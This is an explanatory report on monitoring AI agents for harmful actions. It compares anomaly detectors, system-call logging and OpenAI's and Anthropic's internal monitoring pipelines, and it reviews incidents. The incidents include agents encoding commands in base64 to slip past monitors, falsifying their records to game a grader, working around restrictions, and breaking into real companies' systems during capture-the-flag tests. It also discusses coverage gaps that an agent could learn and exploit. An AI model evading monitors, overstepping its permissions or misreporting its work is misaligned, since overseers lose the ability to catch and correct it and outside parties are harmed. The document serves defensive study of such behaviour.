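A frequency model counts how often each call occurs in past trajectories and treats rare calls as suspicious, so it misses harm made up of common calls. A sequence model counts how often each call follows others. The simplest kind is the n-gram model, in which the probability of a call depends only on the n − 1 calls before it. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) uses n-gram models to generate test tasks for agents, on the grounds that whether a tool call is plausible often depends on the last few calls. This is also a reason to use n-gram models for detection.

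Suppose, with invented numbers, that a log of harmless coding sessions gives these frequencies for what an agent does next:

| Previous call | Read a file | Edit a file | Run tests | Upload a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 10% | 60% | 29.8% | 0.2% |
| Edit a file | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0% |
| Run tests | 20% | 45% | 5% | 30% |

After reading a file, an agent edits it, runs the tests and uploads the result with probability 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 14.4%. The probability that it instead reads a second file and uploads that file straight away is 0.1 × 0.002, or 0.02%. A frequency model would flag neither session, because uploads are common in this log.

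Long sequences are always less probable than short ones, so the detector averages over the m steps from one call to the next:

score = −(1/m) Σ log₁₀ P(cᵢ | cᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the i-th call. The ordinary session scores 0.28 and the odd one 1.85. This log has no upload straight after an edit, so the table has a zero there, which would make such an upload infinitely surprising. To avoid this, developers add a small count to every cell.

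Averaging the surprise of each step works badly on long trajectories. In a session of 1,000 calls, one upload straight after a read raises the average by less than 0.003. The detector could use the most surprising step instead, but a harmless session with 300 file reads would have a 45% chance of containing such an upload.

Other sequence detectors use more than the last call. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) trains a neural network to compress and rebuild a sequence of steps, and to match the sequence with the task. The network then scores how badly a new session fits.

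*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns the permitted order of tool calls from harmless sessions. For example, a clinic's agent looks up symptoms, analyses the patient's description and then recommends a department, so a recommendation made before the symptom lookup breaks the learned order. If the order is normal, a second check tests whether the content makes sense, and would flag sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist. On the researchers' own test, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions in each of two settings, the F1 scores were 0.93 and 0.96. Both settings, a clinic and a purchasing department, have fairly fixed procedures. A coding agent's work is much less regular, and far more of its harmless sessions would probably break the learned order.

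### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model assumes that each visible event comes from an underlying state that nobody observes directly. For tool calls, the state might be a stage of an attack. The model has three parts: the probability π of starting in each state, the probability A of moving from one state to another, and the probability B that a state produces a given event. For states s₁ to sₘ and events o₁ to oₘ, the joint probability is

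P(s, o) = π(s₁) B(o₁ | s₁) × ∏ A(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) B(oₜ | sₜ), with t running from 2 to m.

The software searches for the series of states that maximizes this product. It outputs a state for every call, so a call that is ambiguous on its own can get its label from the calls around it.

*ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes such a model with six attack stages as its states: reconnaissance, building trust, injection of hostile instructions, escalation, spreading to other systems, and removal of data. It represents each tool call as 20 numbers that describe the type of action, the sensitivity of its inputs, the flow of data, the timing and any warning signs in the result. It then applies five rules to the stages inferred over the last ten calls. One rule blocks a network call if it carries data the agent read a few calls earlier and the suspected attack is at a late stage.

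In one of their examples, a banking agent checks a balance, lists the payees, adds a payee and transfers money. The intended labels for these calls are attack stages 1, 2, 4 and 6. The jump from 2 to 4 triggers a warning, and the transfer triggers a block. But the agent would make the same four calls if a customer asked it to pay a new plumber. The model also has no state for ordinary work, so it has to assign even a harmless call to an attack stage.

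Narayan and colleagues have designed ChainWatch but not built it, so it has no measured recall or false-positive rate. They chose the numbers in their five examples by hand, and estimating the transition probabilities will require labelled data.

### Graphs and embeddings

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, represents each session as a graph whose nodes are tool calls. Edges join consecutive calls, as well as any two calls where text from one's result reappears in the other's inputs, as when an agent reads a file and pastes part of it into an email. Each node has one embedding of the call's inputs and another of its result. A classifier trained on labelled sessions outputs the probability that someone has manipulated the session, so "normal" here means similar to the sessions labelled harmless.

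The text mattered much more than the graph. The AUC was 0.64 with only the tool's name, the length of its result and a numerical code for its inputs, and 0.917 with embeddings. XGBoost, a standard program that combines many small decision trees, reached 0.975 on pooled embeddings without a graph. At its default threshold, it caught 93% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7% of harmless ones, which would mean about 10,000 false alarms in Anthropic's July log.

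The graph version was worse at detecting small changes. In one run, it detected 87% of attacks that altered both a tool's inputs and its results, but only 37% of those that altered inputs alone. The payments agent's mistake, one wrong password in an otherwise normal command, is about the smallest possible change to an input.

These results may be too favourable. All 3,797 attacked sessions in the main dataset came from one model, while the 605 harmless ones came from eight, so the classifier could have picked up on that model's style. Zavrak did catch a related problem. When sessions from the same task appeared in both training and testing, the AUC without text rose from 0.64 to 0.90, because the classifier had memorised which tools went with which tasks.

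Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They calculated that if 2% of sessions were attacked, one of their own detectors, with an AUC of 0.879, would have a precision of 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. This implies that the detector is only about four times as likely to flag an attacked session as a harmless one. In the July log, about one in 5,800 of its flags would be correct.

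The trained detectors also did not generalize to new data. Those trained on AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark, scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, which is no better than guessing. One of them reached 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself. Even within AgentDrift, the best detectors became the worst when fewer than about half the tool calls involved tools seen in training. A prompted language model trained on neither benchmark reached 0.930 on AgentDojo. However, with an open model as the prompted detector, over 90% of alerts would be false at a 2% attack rate.

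### What the operating system records

A tool call shows what the agent asked for, and its result shows what the tool returned, but either can differ from what the machine did. The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls access to files, networks and running programs. A program must send it a request, known as a system call, to open a file or contact another computer. If a tampered tool reads a password file during a routine request for a project's status, the transcript may show only the status request, while the system call log shows that the tool opened the password file.

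King and colleagues collected both kinds of record from the same sessions. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code 4,047 times, each in its own isolated container. About half the sessions used third-party tool servers, some of which the researchers had tampered with. In the others, harmful instructions could come from a file, a web page, the agent's stored memory or the user. The researchers kept each session's transcript, its list of available tools and a log of 15 types of system call. The logs averaged about 3,500 events per session.

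The researchers counted a session as malicious only if the planted attack had a visible effect. After dropping 396 unclear cases, they had 1,358 malicious sessions and 2,293 negatives. Ordinary detectors received 57 numbers computed from the system calls, such as how many programs started, and 29 computed from the transcript and tool list. Language models received text, with a short summary in place of the raw system calls.

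The table gives the AUC when the detectors faced a family of attacks that was absent from their training sessions or examples.

| Detector | Transcript and tools | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost (decision trees) | 0.689 | 0.733 | 0.840 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN (pretrained on tables) | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| TabICL (pretrained on tables) | 0.636 | 0.764 | 0.801 |
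| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3-80B, prompted | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.672 | 0.741 | 0.723 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.713 | 0.901 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

Every detector did better with system calls than with the transcript, and seven of the ten did best with both. The value of each record depended on the attack. When a tool secretly copied data into a log file, the average AUC across detectors was 0.59 with the transcript and 0.98 with system calls. When a planted document manipulated the agent's answer, the transcript did better, with an average AUC of 0.91 against 0.70 for system calls, because the attack changed only text. These two comparisons come from an easier test, in which the detectors had seen the same kinds of attack in training.

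King and colleagues also measured recall at fixed false-positive rates, again with familiar kinds of attack, on the sessions with third-party tool servers.

| Detector | Records used | Recall at 1% | Recall at 5% | Recall at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Both | 86.2% | 93.6% | 97.0% |
| TabPFN | Both | 85.6% | 92.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | System calls | 82.2% | 99.3% | 100% |
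| Qwen3-80B, prompted | Both | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.3% |

The prompted model gave so many sessions identical scores that every threshold either caught almost nothing or produced a false-positive rate of at least 7.3%. The other three did well, but the researchers chose the thresholds using the test sessions. Like the earlier test sets, this one has too few negative sessions (1,140) to show how a detector would perform at the false-positive rate required for the July log.

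Part of the success may also come from the planted attacks sending data to reserved internet addresses that no real service uses, which the researchers chose for safety. When King and colleagues hid addresses and the names of temporary files during both training and testing, the fine-tuned Llama's AUC fell from 0.922 to 0.759. Hiding them also removes real evidence about destinations, so the drop doesn't show how much of the original score was artificial. The decision trees weren't given these addresses or names, so their scores are probably more reliable.

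The typical malicious session looked almost the same as the typical harmless one, with a median of seven programs started in both groups. At the 99th percentile, harmless sessions started 63 programs and malicious ones started 23,453. Much of the difference therefore comes from sessions with extreme activity, and a quiet attack may leave ordinary counts. The order of system calls didn't help. Four neural networks given the raw stream of events had average AUCs between 0.52 and 0.58, while a network given the summary reached 0.84. The median session lasted under nine seconds, so it is unclear how these results would apply to an agent that works for 30 hours.

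### When unusual activity is harmless

Anomaly detection can pick out harmful sessions only if they are unusual and most harmless sessions are not. Falco, a widely used open-source security program, has default rules that flag actions considered suspicious on a server. When King and colleagues applied the rules they could check against system calls, every session triggered at least one, so a triggered rule did not distinguish malicious sessions from harmless ones.

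| Falco rule | Harmless sessions | Malicious sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted program reads a sensitive file | 100% | 100% |
| Program creates a hidden file | 99.9% | 100% |
| Untrusted program starts a command shell | 99.3% | 99.2% |

Claude Code does all three in normal use: it starts shells to run commands, opens system files while loading software, and keeps temporary data in hidden files. The rules describe normal behavior for a server, which differs from normal behavior for an agent.

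Rules against taking administrator privileges have the same weakness, since installing software often requires them. One developer tested such a rule on matched pairs of sessions, and it fired on 33 harmful and 33 harmless ones. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) similarly reports on a rule that flags any agent that retrieves something from memory and then sends a message. Across 13 models, the rule fired on about 41% of harmless sessions. An agent that looks up a deadline and emails it to the team performs the same operations, except for the recipient, as one that leaks a secret.

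Even a well-calibrated baseline can stop fitting when the software changes. King and colleagues tested their detectors on 592 sessions from a different agent, built on Mistral's Devstral 2. TabPFN's average AUC was only 0.66, and they traced its worst result to the number of temporary files, since Claude Code always creates some and the new agent created none in 57% of sessions. XGBoost still reached 0.84 with the same inputs.

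Harm can also look normal. A sequence model built on tool names would give the payments agent's session a perfectly ordinary score.

One option is to give the detector context that helps separate harmful actions from harmless ones. The memory rule would do better if it could compare the recipient with the user's request. A Falco-style rule for connections to non-standard ports fired on 13.4% of malicious sessions and 4.6% of harmless ones, so a connection's destination can provide information that the fact of connecting does not, though it is still a weak signal by itself.

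Another option is to use anomaly detection only as the first stage of a two-stage scan. If XGBoost's figures at a 5% false-positive rate held for the July log, it would pass on about 7,000 harmless runs and probably five or six of the harmful ones. At the earlier estimate of 1.2 cents per run, a language model could read these for about $85, instead of $1,700 for the whole log. The saving grows with the length of the transcripts. However, the second stage cannot recover harmful runs that the first discards. TraceAegis instead runs its content check on sessions that have passed its check on order, and flags a session that fails either one. This can catch harmful sessions that follow a normal order, but it does not clear harmless sessions that the first check has already flagged.

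*AgentShield* (2026) plants decoy tools that no legitimate task needs, so it doesn't have to define what counts as unusual. A call to one is strong evidence that something has taken over the agent. The researchers then used these calls as labels to train a classifier on 30 features of behaviour, such as how much data an agent gathered before changing anything. It caught 99.1% of compromised sessions and flagged none of 525 harmless ones. By the rule of three, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 800 false alarms in the July log. The labels also cover only agents that called a decoy, so they miss any agent that does harm with its real tools, as the payments agent did.

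### Records the agent cannot change

All of these methods assume that the log is accurate. Until the summer of 2026, there was little evidence that agents could make it inaccurate. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, collected by mid-2026, in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 cases the agent overstepped its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs. METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

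The collection can't show how often agents succeed in hiding what they do, because an agent that erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear in it. METR took 18 of the cases from its own tests, picking the most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, nearly all published by Anthropic, and companies shared the last two anonymously. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

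The Hugging Face incident in July provided the missing examples of small falsifications, which METR found in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents worked extensively to alter their records because they wrongly believed that the program scoring their task would read them. These agents had joined an unauthorised message board and were trying to cheat, so the 7% isn't an estimate for agents in general. But small falsifications matter because a harmful episode may consist of a single command, and a monitor that reads only the transcript has no other record to check it against.

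A second record, produced by something other than the agent, can be used to check the transcript. System calls can show which program ran, regardless of what the transcript contains. A gateway between the agent and its tools can log each request and reply, and ChainWatch and TraceAegis both collect their data there. Developers have to add this logging themselves because the Model Context Protocol, the standard that many agents use to connect to tools, does not require it. A gateway also misses anything an agent does on its own machine without calling an outside tool.

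The extra record is only useful if the agent can't alter it too. King and colleagues ran their recorder inside the same container as the agent and assumed it worked properly. They note that an agent could in principle interfere with it. Attempts would show up in the log, but none of their detectors used that information. Sending each record immediately to a separate machine the agent can't access would protect everything logged before the agent interfered.

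A monitor with both records could also look for disagreements between them. A command that appears in the transcript but not among the programs the kernel started would be much stronger evidence than an unusual sequence of calls, because an honest session should rarely produce such a mismatch. King and colleagues' detectors receive counts from both records but do not compare the records event by event. That would require matching each system call to its tool call, which the researchers describe as an open problem.

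## What companies report from continuous monitoring of their own agents

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures from monitoring their own employees' agents. Harm occurs in these logs at its natural rate, whereas researchers who build test sets have to include far more harm than a real log contains. Those researchers know which runs are harmful, but nobody has such a list for the companies' logs to check the monitor against.

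### OpenAI's monitor of internal coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described an offline monitor that reads the work of its employees' coding agents. The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most powerful models. It received the agent's chain of thought and tool calls, along with everything the agent had read. OpenAI said it covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and that the rest came mainly from custom or local setups. The monitor grades what it finds by severity, and OpenAI says people review the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

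OpenAI's examples mostly show agents trying too hard to finish a task. Some tried to get commands past monitors by encoding them in base64, a way of writing data as plain letters and digits. Others called copies of themselves to get around a restriction, or tried to upload files to the public internet. One agent, after receiving the question "What is the time" hundreds of times, began replying with its own instructions, including one to delete the folder that holds a user's login keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion. It reported no evidence that its agents had motives beyond the assigned task.

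IT Brief UK reports that the monitor had by then run for five months and processed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of these were tests by OpenAI's own staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and more serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

The monitor raised 1,000 moderate alerts over five months, or about 46 a week. If "tens of millions" of trajectories means 20 million to 90 million, it raised one for every 20,000 to 90,000 trajectories. The rate for ordinary work was lower, because the 1,000 include alerts from the tests.

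### What a count of zero can show

The monitor covered nearly the whole log, so the main uncertainty about the zero count at the highest severity is the monitor's recall, not sampling error. If the log held k cases of that severity, and the monitor recognised each one independently with probability r (its recall), it would have flagged none of them with probability (1 − r)ᵏ. The chance of missing every case is 1% for two cases at 90% recall, about 6% for four cases at 50% recall, and about 5% for 28 cases at 10% recall.

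The assumption that misses are independent is doubtful here. An agent that was scheming coherently would try to look harmless, and a disguise that worked once would probably work again. Recall for such runs could be close to zero, in which case a count of zero puts no limit on how many there were. That count is better evidence against clumsy scheming, where the agent writes its plan in its chain of thought.

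It also applies only to the traffic the monitor read. The attack on Hugging Face four months later grew out of cybersecurity tests, not employees' coding sessions. Even within coding work, the unread part may be riskier than average, because custom setups are the most likely to lack normal safeguards. In a log of 20 million trajectories, 0.1% is 20,000. The deleted computing jobs at Anthropic are an example of this risk. According to rud.is, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted the jobs.

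### Anthropic's two monitors

Anthropic described its offline monitoring in an April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview. Two monitors, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, read the activity of most internal users. The completion-only monitor reads the agent's reasoning and any tool call from a single step. The prompt-and-completion monitor also reads the agent's input at that step, including the user's request and the earlier tool calls and results. The share of traffic each monitor reads depends on the traffic's source.

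| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | Completion only | All |
| Other steps with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Completion only | 5% |
| Steps with a tool call that takes an action, from the most common agent software | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
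| All traffic | Prompt and completion | A further 0.02% |
| Anything the completion-only monitor flags | Prompt and completion | All |

The rates had not changed by August, according to rud.is's summary of that month's edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had moved the prompt-and-completion monitor to the newer Opus 4.8, and about half of the text from common agent software reached that monitor at some point. The summary describes the 0.02% sampling as inconsistent.

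In the invented payments example, the completion-only monitor would read the command that ran the tests and the agent's reasoning, but not the settings file. If the live password appeared in the reasoning, the monitor might flag the step, and the second monitor would then read the step along with the file. If the reasoning covered only running the tests, detection would depend on the 25% sample.

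### How far partial sampling reaches

A 25% sample of steps covers more than a quarter of the actions, because each new prompt normally repeats the earlier part of the session and the monitor can judge those earlier actions too. The table gives the chance that a harmful action appears in at least one sampled step or its prompt, assuming Anthropic samples each step independently. The 10% row is for comparison with an earlier version of the system.

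| Share of steps read | Harmful action is the last | 10 more steps follow | 48 more steps follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 96% | practically certain |
| 10% | 10% | 69% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 9% |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% |

Coverage is therefore good for harm early in a session but poor for harm at the end. The payments agent's last tool call deleted the customer records, so the result, with the 212 deletions, appears only in the prompt for its closing message. If Anthropic samples only steps that contain a tool call, at a rate of 25%, the second monitor would have a one in four chance of reading the deletion command and almost no chance of reading its result, unless the first monitor flagged something.

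Very long sessions also weaken the effect. When a session outgrows the model's context window, Claude Code replaces older parts of it with a summary, so later prompts may no longer contain the harmful command. A monitor may also miss a command that is in the text it reads, as Martin and Roger's experiments with padded transcripts showed.

Anthropic also argues for accepting incomplete coverage because a model that attacked at all would probably do so more than once, giving the monitors several chances to catch it. Suppose a model attacks with probability p at each of n opportunities, independently. The probability of exactly one attack is highest when p = 1/n, where it equals (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹. This falls towards 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. Even at this rate, the model would have about a 63% chance of attacking either never or at least twice when n is large.

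But the chance that the model never attacks makes up more than half of that 63%. If the model does attack at this rate, there is about a 58% chance that it attacks only once, and that chance is higher at lower rates. The argument is sound for a model that attacks often, but it gives little reassurance about very rare attacks and none about accidents, which may happen only once.

### From flags to fifty trajectories a week

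In the April figures, the completion-only monitor flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it read. The prompt-and-completion monitor flagged 1%, up from 0.3% before Anthropic let it write out its reasoning first. Few of these flags reach a person. A second stage filters out common kinds of false alarm, removing 95% of the prompt-and-completion monitor's flags. A summarising tool then condenses what is left and picks out the most concerning actions. Researchers receive about 30 summaries a week from the prompt-and-completion monitor, and across the whole pipeline they read about 50 trajectories.

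Anthropic did not say in April how many flags these percentages represent, but the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) gave figures for an earlier version of the system. The first stage produced around 10,000 flags a week, and a researcher read about 20 of the flagged transcripts, or one in 500. If the April system also produced 10,000 flags, a filter that removed 95% would leave 500, and the summarising tool would select about 30 of those to report to a researcher. At the ten minutes per flag assumed earlier, reading 50 trajectories a week takes about eight hours. Reading all 500 would take two full-time reviewers, and reading 10,000 would take about 40.

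Which incidents the pipeline passes to researchers matters as much as how many. Anthropic reports that the pipeline found several of the most important dangerous actions that Mythos Preview took inside the company, as well as dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. The pipeline also flagged two incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but did not pass them to a researcher, probably because the second stage focuses on paths to catastrophe.

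Staff then post strange behaviour on an internal messaging channel and decide how much effort to spend investigating it. Anthropic says it is less likely to pursue failures that are rare and have no clear path to a major incident. This is a sensible use of scarce time, but staff who work this way would tend to set aside a single harmful act of a new kind. Anthropic also says it has not tested how well its investigations catch a misaligned model.

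OpenAI's 46 moderate alerts a week and Anthropic's 50 trajectories measure different things, although the numbers are close. OpenAI counts conversations that its monitor graded above a fixed level, so more misbehaviour should produce more alerts. Anthropic's pipeline selects the most concerning material, and researchers read roughly as much as they have time for, so their list could still contain 50 trajectories in a week with ten times as many harmful runs.

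### How Anthropic's coverage grew during 2026

The February system covered only Claude Code. A supervisor running on Claude Opus 4.5 checked at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. A small minority had opted out, some because they worked with customers' data that the monitor could not yet handle with enough privacy. Anthropic reported that neither the supervisor nor employees had found any action in real use that would significantly contribute to one of its catastrophe scenarios.

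By April Anthropic had raised the sampling rate for actions to 25%, added the completion-only monitor and begun to sample traffic from outside the common agent software. It had also found that early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks and in rare cases appeared to cover them up. Anthropic could hardly have found this behavior in February, since the model was new, so the finding is weak evidence of whether the older monitor was missing things.

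On August 31, after the summer's incidents, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents, but it gave no percentage. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, which is roughly what had happened in the case of the deleted jobs.

### The two systems compared

| | OpenAI, March 2026 | Anthropic, April to August 2026 |
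|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 99.9% of internal coding traffic | From all of it down to 0.02%, depending on the traffic; wider after August 31 |
| Model used as monitor | GPT-5.4 Thinking, plus others including older models | Claude Opus 4.6, later also Opus 4.8 |
| Agent's chain of thought | Monitor reads it | Both monitors read it |
| Stages | Monitor grades severity; people review the more serious cases | Two monitors, a filter, a summarising tool, then people |
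| Human workload | About 46 moderate alerts a week, many from tests | About 50 trajectories a week |

OpenAI's coverage figure is much higher than Anthropic's, but it applies only to coding traffic and may exclude the traffic where Anthropic's rates are lowest. The fairest comparison is between OpenAI's coding agents and Anthropic's most common agent software. For these, OpenAI's monitor reads almost every trajectory in full, while Anthropic's reads almost every step out of context and a quarter of the actions in context.

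The companies also chose different kinds of monitor. OpenAI uses its most powerful models, so a model may be judging another copy of itself. Critics object that a scheming model would not report its own copies. A researcher who works on the system replied that the main misbehaviour so far is an obsession with appearing to complete the task, which the most capable model is best suited to catch. The researcher added that OpenAI reads every trajectory several times with different monitors. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 watch the stronger Mythos Preview. An older model has less reason, if any, to collude with a newer one, but it may fail to understand what the newer one is doing. By the summer, Anthropic's newer models included an internal one, known only as Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

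Both systems depend on agents continuing to write down what they intend. Developers try not to train on a model's chain of thought, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic found in the spring that it had accidentally done this in a fraction of its training runs. It traced the error to several misconfigurations and added technical protections.

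Neither company reports how many of the trajectories that people read were harmful, so outsiders cannot calculate precision. The companies also do not report reviewer hours or estimate the harm among flags that no person opens. OpenAI gives its total only as "tens of millions", and Anthropic gives percentages without totals. Reading a small random sample of the unopened flags each week would provide an estimate of the harm among them with little effort.

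Anthropic says that its monitoring can be disabled in simple ways, and that an AI with enough awareness of its situation could predict some of the gaps in coverage. It describes these weaknesses only in an unpublished version, to keep them out of search results and future training data. The company expects its current models not to exploit the gaps, so it treats them as a fixed loss of recall. That is reasonable for accidents, which happen regardless of where the gaps are, but it would fail for an agent that learned where they were.

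A published coverage rate is also accurate only if the monitoring is working. According to rud.is, the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for all traffic from the outside contractors who rate Claude's answers, about 133 million exchanges. The same setting also disabled the log of the classifiers' flags, so the log could not have revealed the problem. Anthropic later ran a classifier over the transcripts it had kept. The classifier flagged 62, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse in them, leaving aside deliberate tests. These were people's conversations with a model, not agent runs, but a monitor for agents could also fail without anyone noticing.

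### Training runs and tests

The April pipeline did not cover most evaluations or reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. Anthropic had logged all the training trajectories and most of the evaluation ones, so staff could search them later. The break-ins that Anthropic found in July happened during evaluations, where it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In thezvi's view, the break-ins undercut the company's claim that its monitoring would detect serious misbehaviour by models, because Anthropic did not look through the 141,006 runs until events at OpenAI prompted it to.

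Monitoring during training has also caught problems. In February 2026, Anthropic saw Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. But these habits appeared across many runs, and Anthropic warned in April that its training monitors might not reliably catch rare dangerous actions.

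Human review was a bottleneck here too. By the spring, the company was producing new training environments faster than people could judge the ones its monitors flagged. It froze all changes for about a month and in that time flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. When flags are this common, precision is a minor problem, and the difficulty is finding people to deal with them.

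Between July 25 and 28, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several companies' models, with the models' usual safeguards off and internet access deliberately allowed. Models acted against real targets in ten of the runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions. According to rud.is, all the incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating occurred on traffic that the company sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, a monitor would have had about a 9% chance of reading at least one step of a 49-step run. The true chance may have been lower, because Anthropic described the 0.2% rate as applying to internal traffic, and the institute ran these tests itself.

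### Google, Meta and outside reviewers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment in which Google and Meta took part with Anthropic and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026. METR studied the four companies' monitoring, and had access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). This conclusion is about what agents could have done during that month, and it doesn't measure what they did. Because it is about the companies in general, it also doesn't show whether Google's or Meta's monitoring is better or worse than the two systems above.

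In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight and base it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. With access only to the report, reviewers can test whether an argument follows from its stated facts, but they would need the monitoring records to check the sampling rates or the weekly workload.

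Anthropic has since begun to publish separate accounts of misbehaviour between its risk reports. The first-hand examples in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, fall into four groups:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
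- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and judged that the cases identified so far had minimal real-world impact. These cases resemble those at OpenAI in which agents worked around restrictions to finish a task. None of the four behaviours requires coherent scheming, so a company could observe all of them and still truthfully report zero cases at a severity level reserved for scheming.

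## Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, Anthropic had reviewed only a sample of its own test transcripts, so it had to search its stored records to learn whether its models had done anything similar. It searched three times in seven weeks: 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in July, a set of overlooked runs in August, and finally about 481 million transcripts of many kinds.

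### The July review

Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, after seeing runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents. People could not have read the runs that quickly, because spending one minute on each would have taken about 2,350 hours. Because the collection was large and Anthropic wanted to disclose any incidents soon, it used an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look and what to open.

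All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, had supplied the environments. The prompt ruled out an internet connection, but one was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look. Claude didn't have to break out of anything, as a correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* also says. A search for escapes would therefore have missed the incidents, and the search had to look for contact with outside addresses instead.

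In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 made no progress against its assigned target, found a real company with nearly the same name and broke into the company's web application. It took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real, but continued anyway.

Claude Mythos 5 found a document with instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. Claude published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose scanner leaked credentials that Claude used to enter that company's database.

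The third incident involved an internal research model whose target machine had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model scanned about 9,000 addresses looking for the machine and broke into one company's application with basic techniques. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

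Finding these transcripts was much faster than working out what had happened in them. The three runs that Anthropic studied most closely contain between about 1,300 and 2,100 actions each. Its July report on the Opus 4.7 runs mentions stolen credentials and database access, and the September report adds that Claude deleted a user's account. Anthropic made two corrections to the September report a day later. The malicious package had been online for less than an hour, not 90 minutes, and the research model had entered one neighbouring system, not several.

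### The runs that the review left out

The fourth incident, from January, was among the runs Anthropic's staff came across in August while gathering transcripts for METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software stopped the command from working, and seven later attempts to quit also failed. The model then broke into another organisation's machine, used a password it found there to become administrator, and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget.

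A search can miss a harmful run because the run is not in the set that the monitor or reviewer reads (an error of inclusion), or because the monitor or reviewer reads it and fails to identify the harm (an error of recognition). A search that includes 80% of the harmful runs and recognises 90% of those finds 72% of all harmful runs. A perfect reader would raise that only to 80%.

Anthropic missed the January incident because it was not in the 141,006 runs it had reviewed. Having people reread all of those runs, or a random sample of them, would not have revealed it. Anthropic recognised the incident once it scanned the transcripts it had overlooked.

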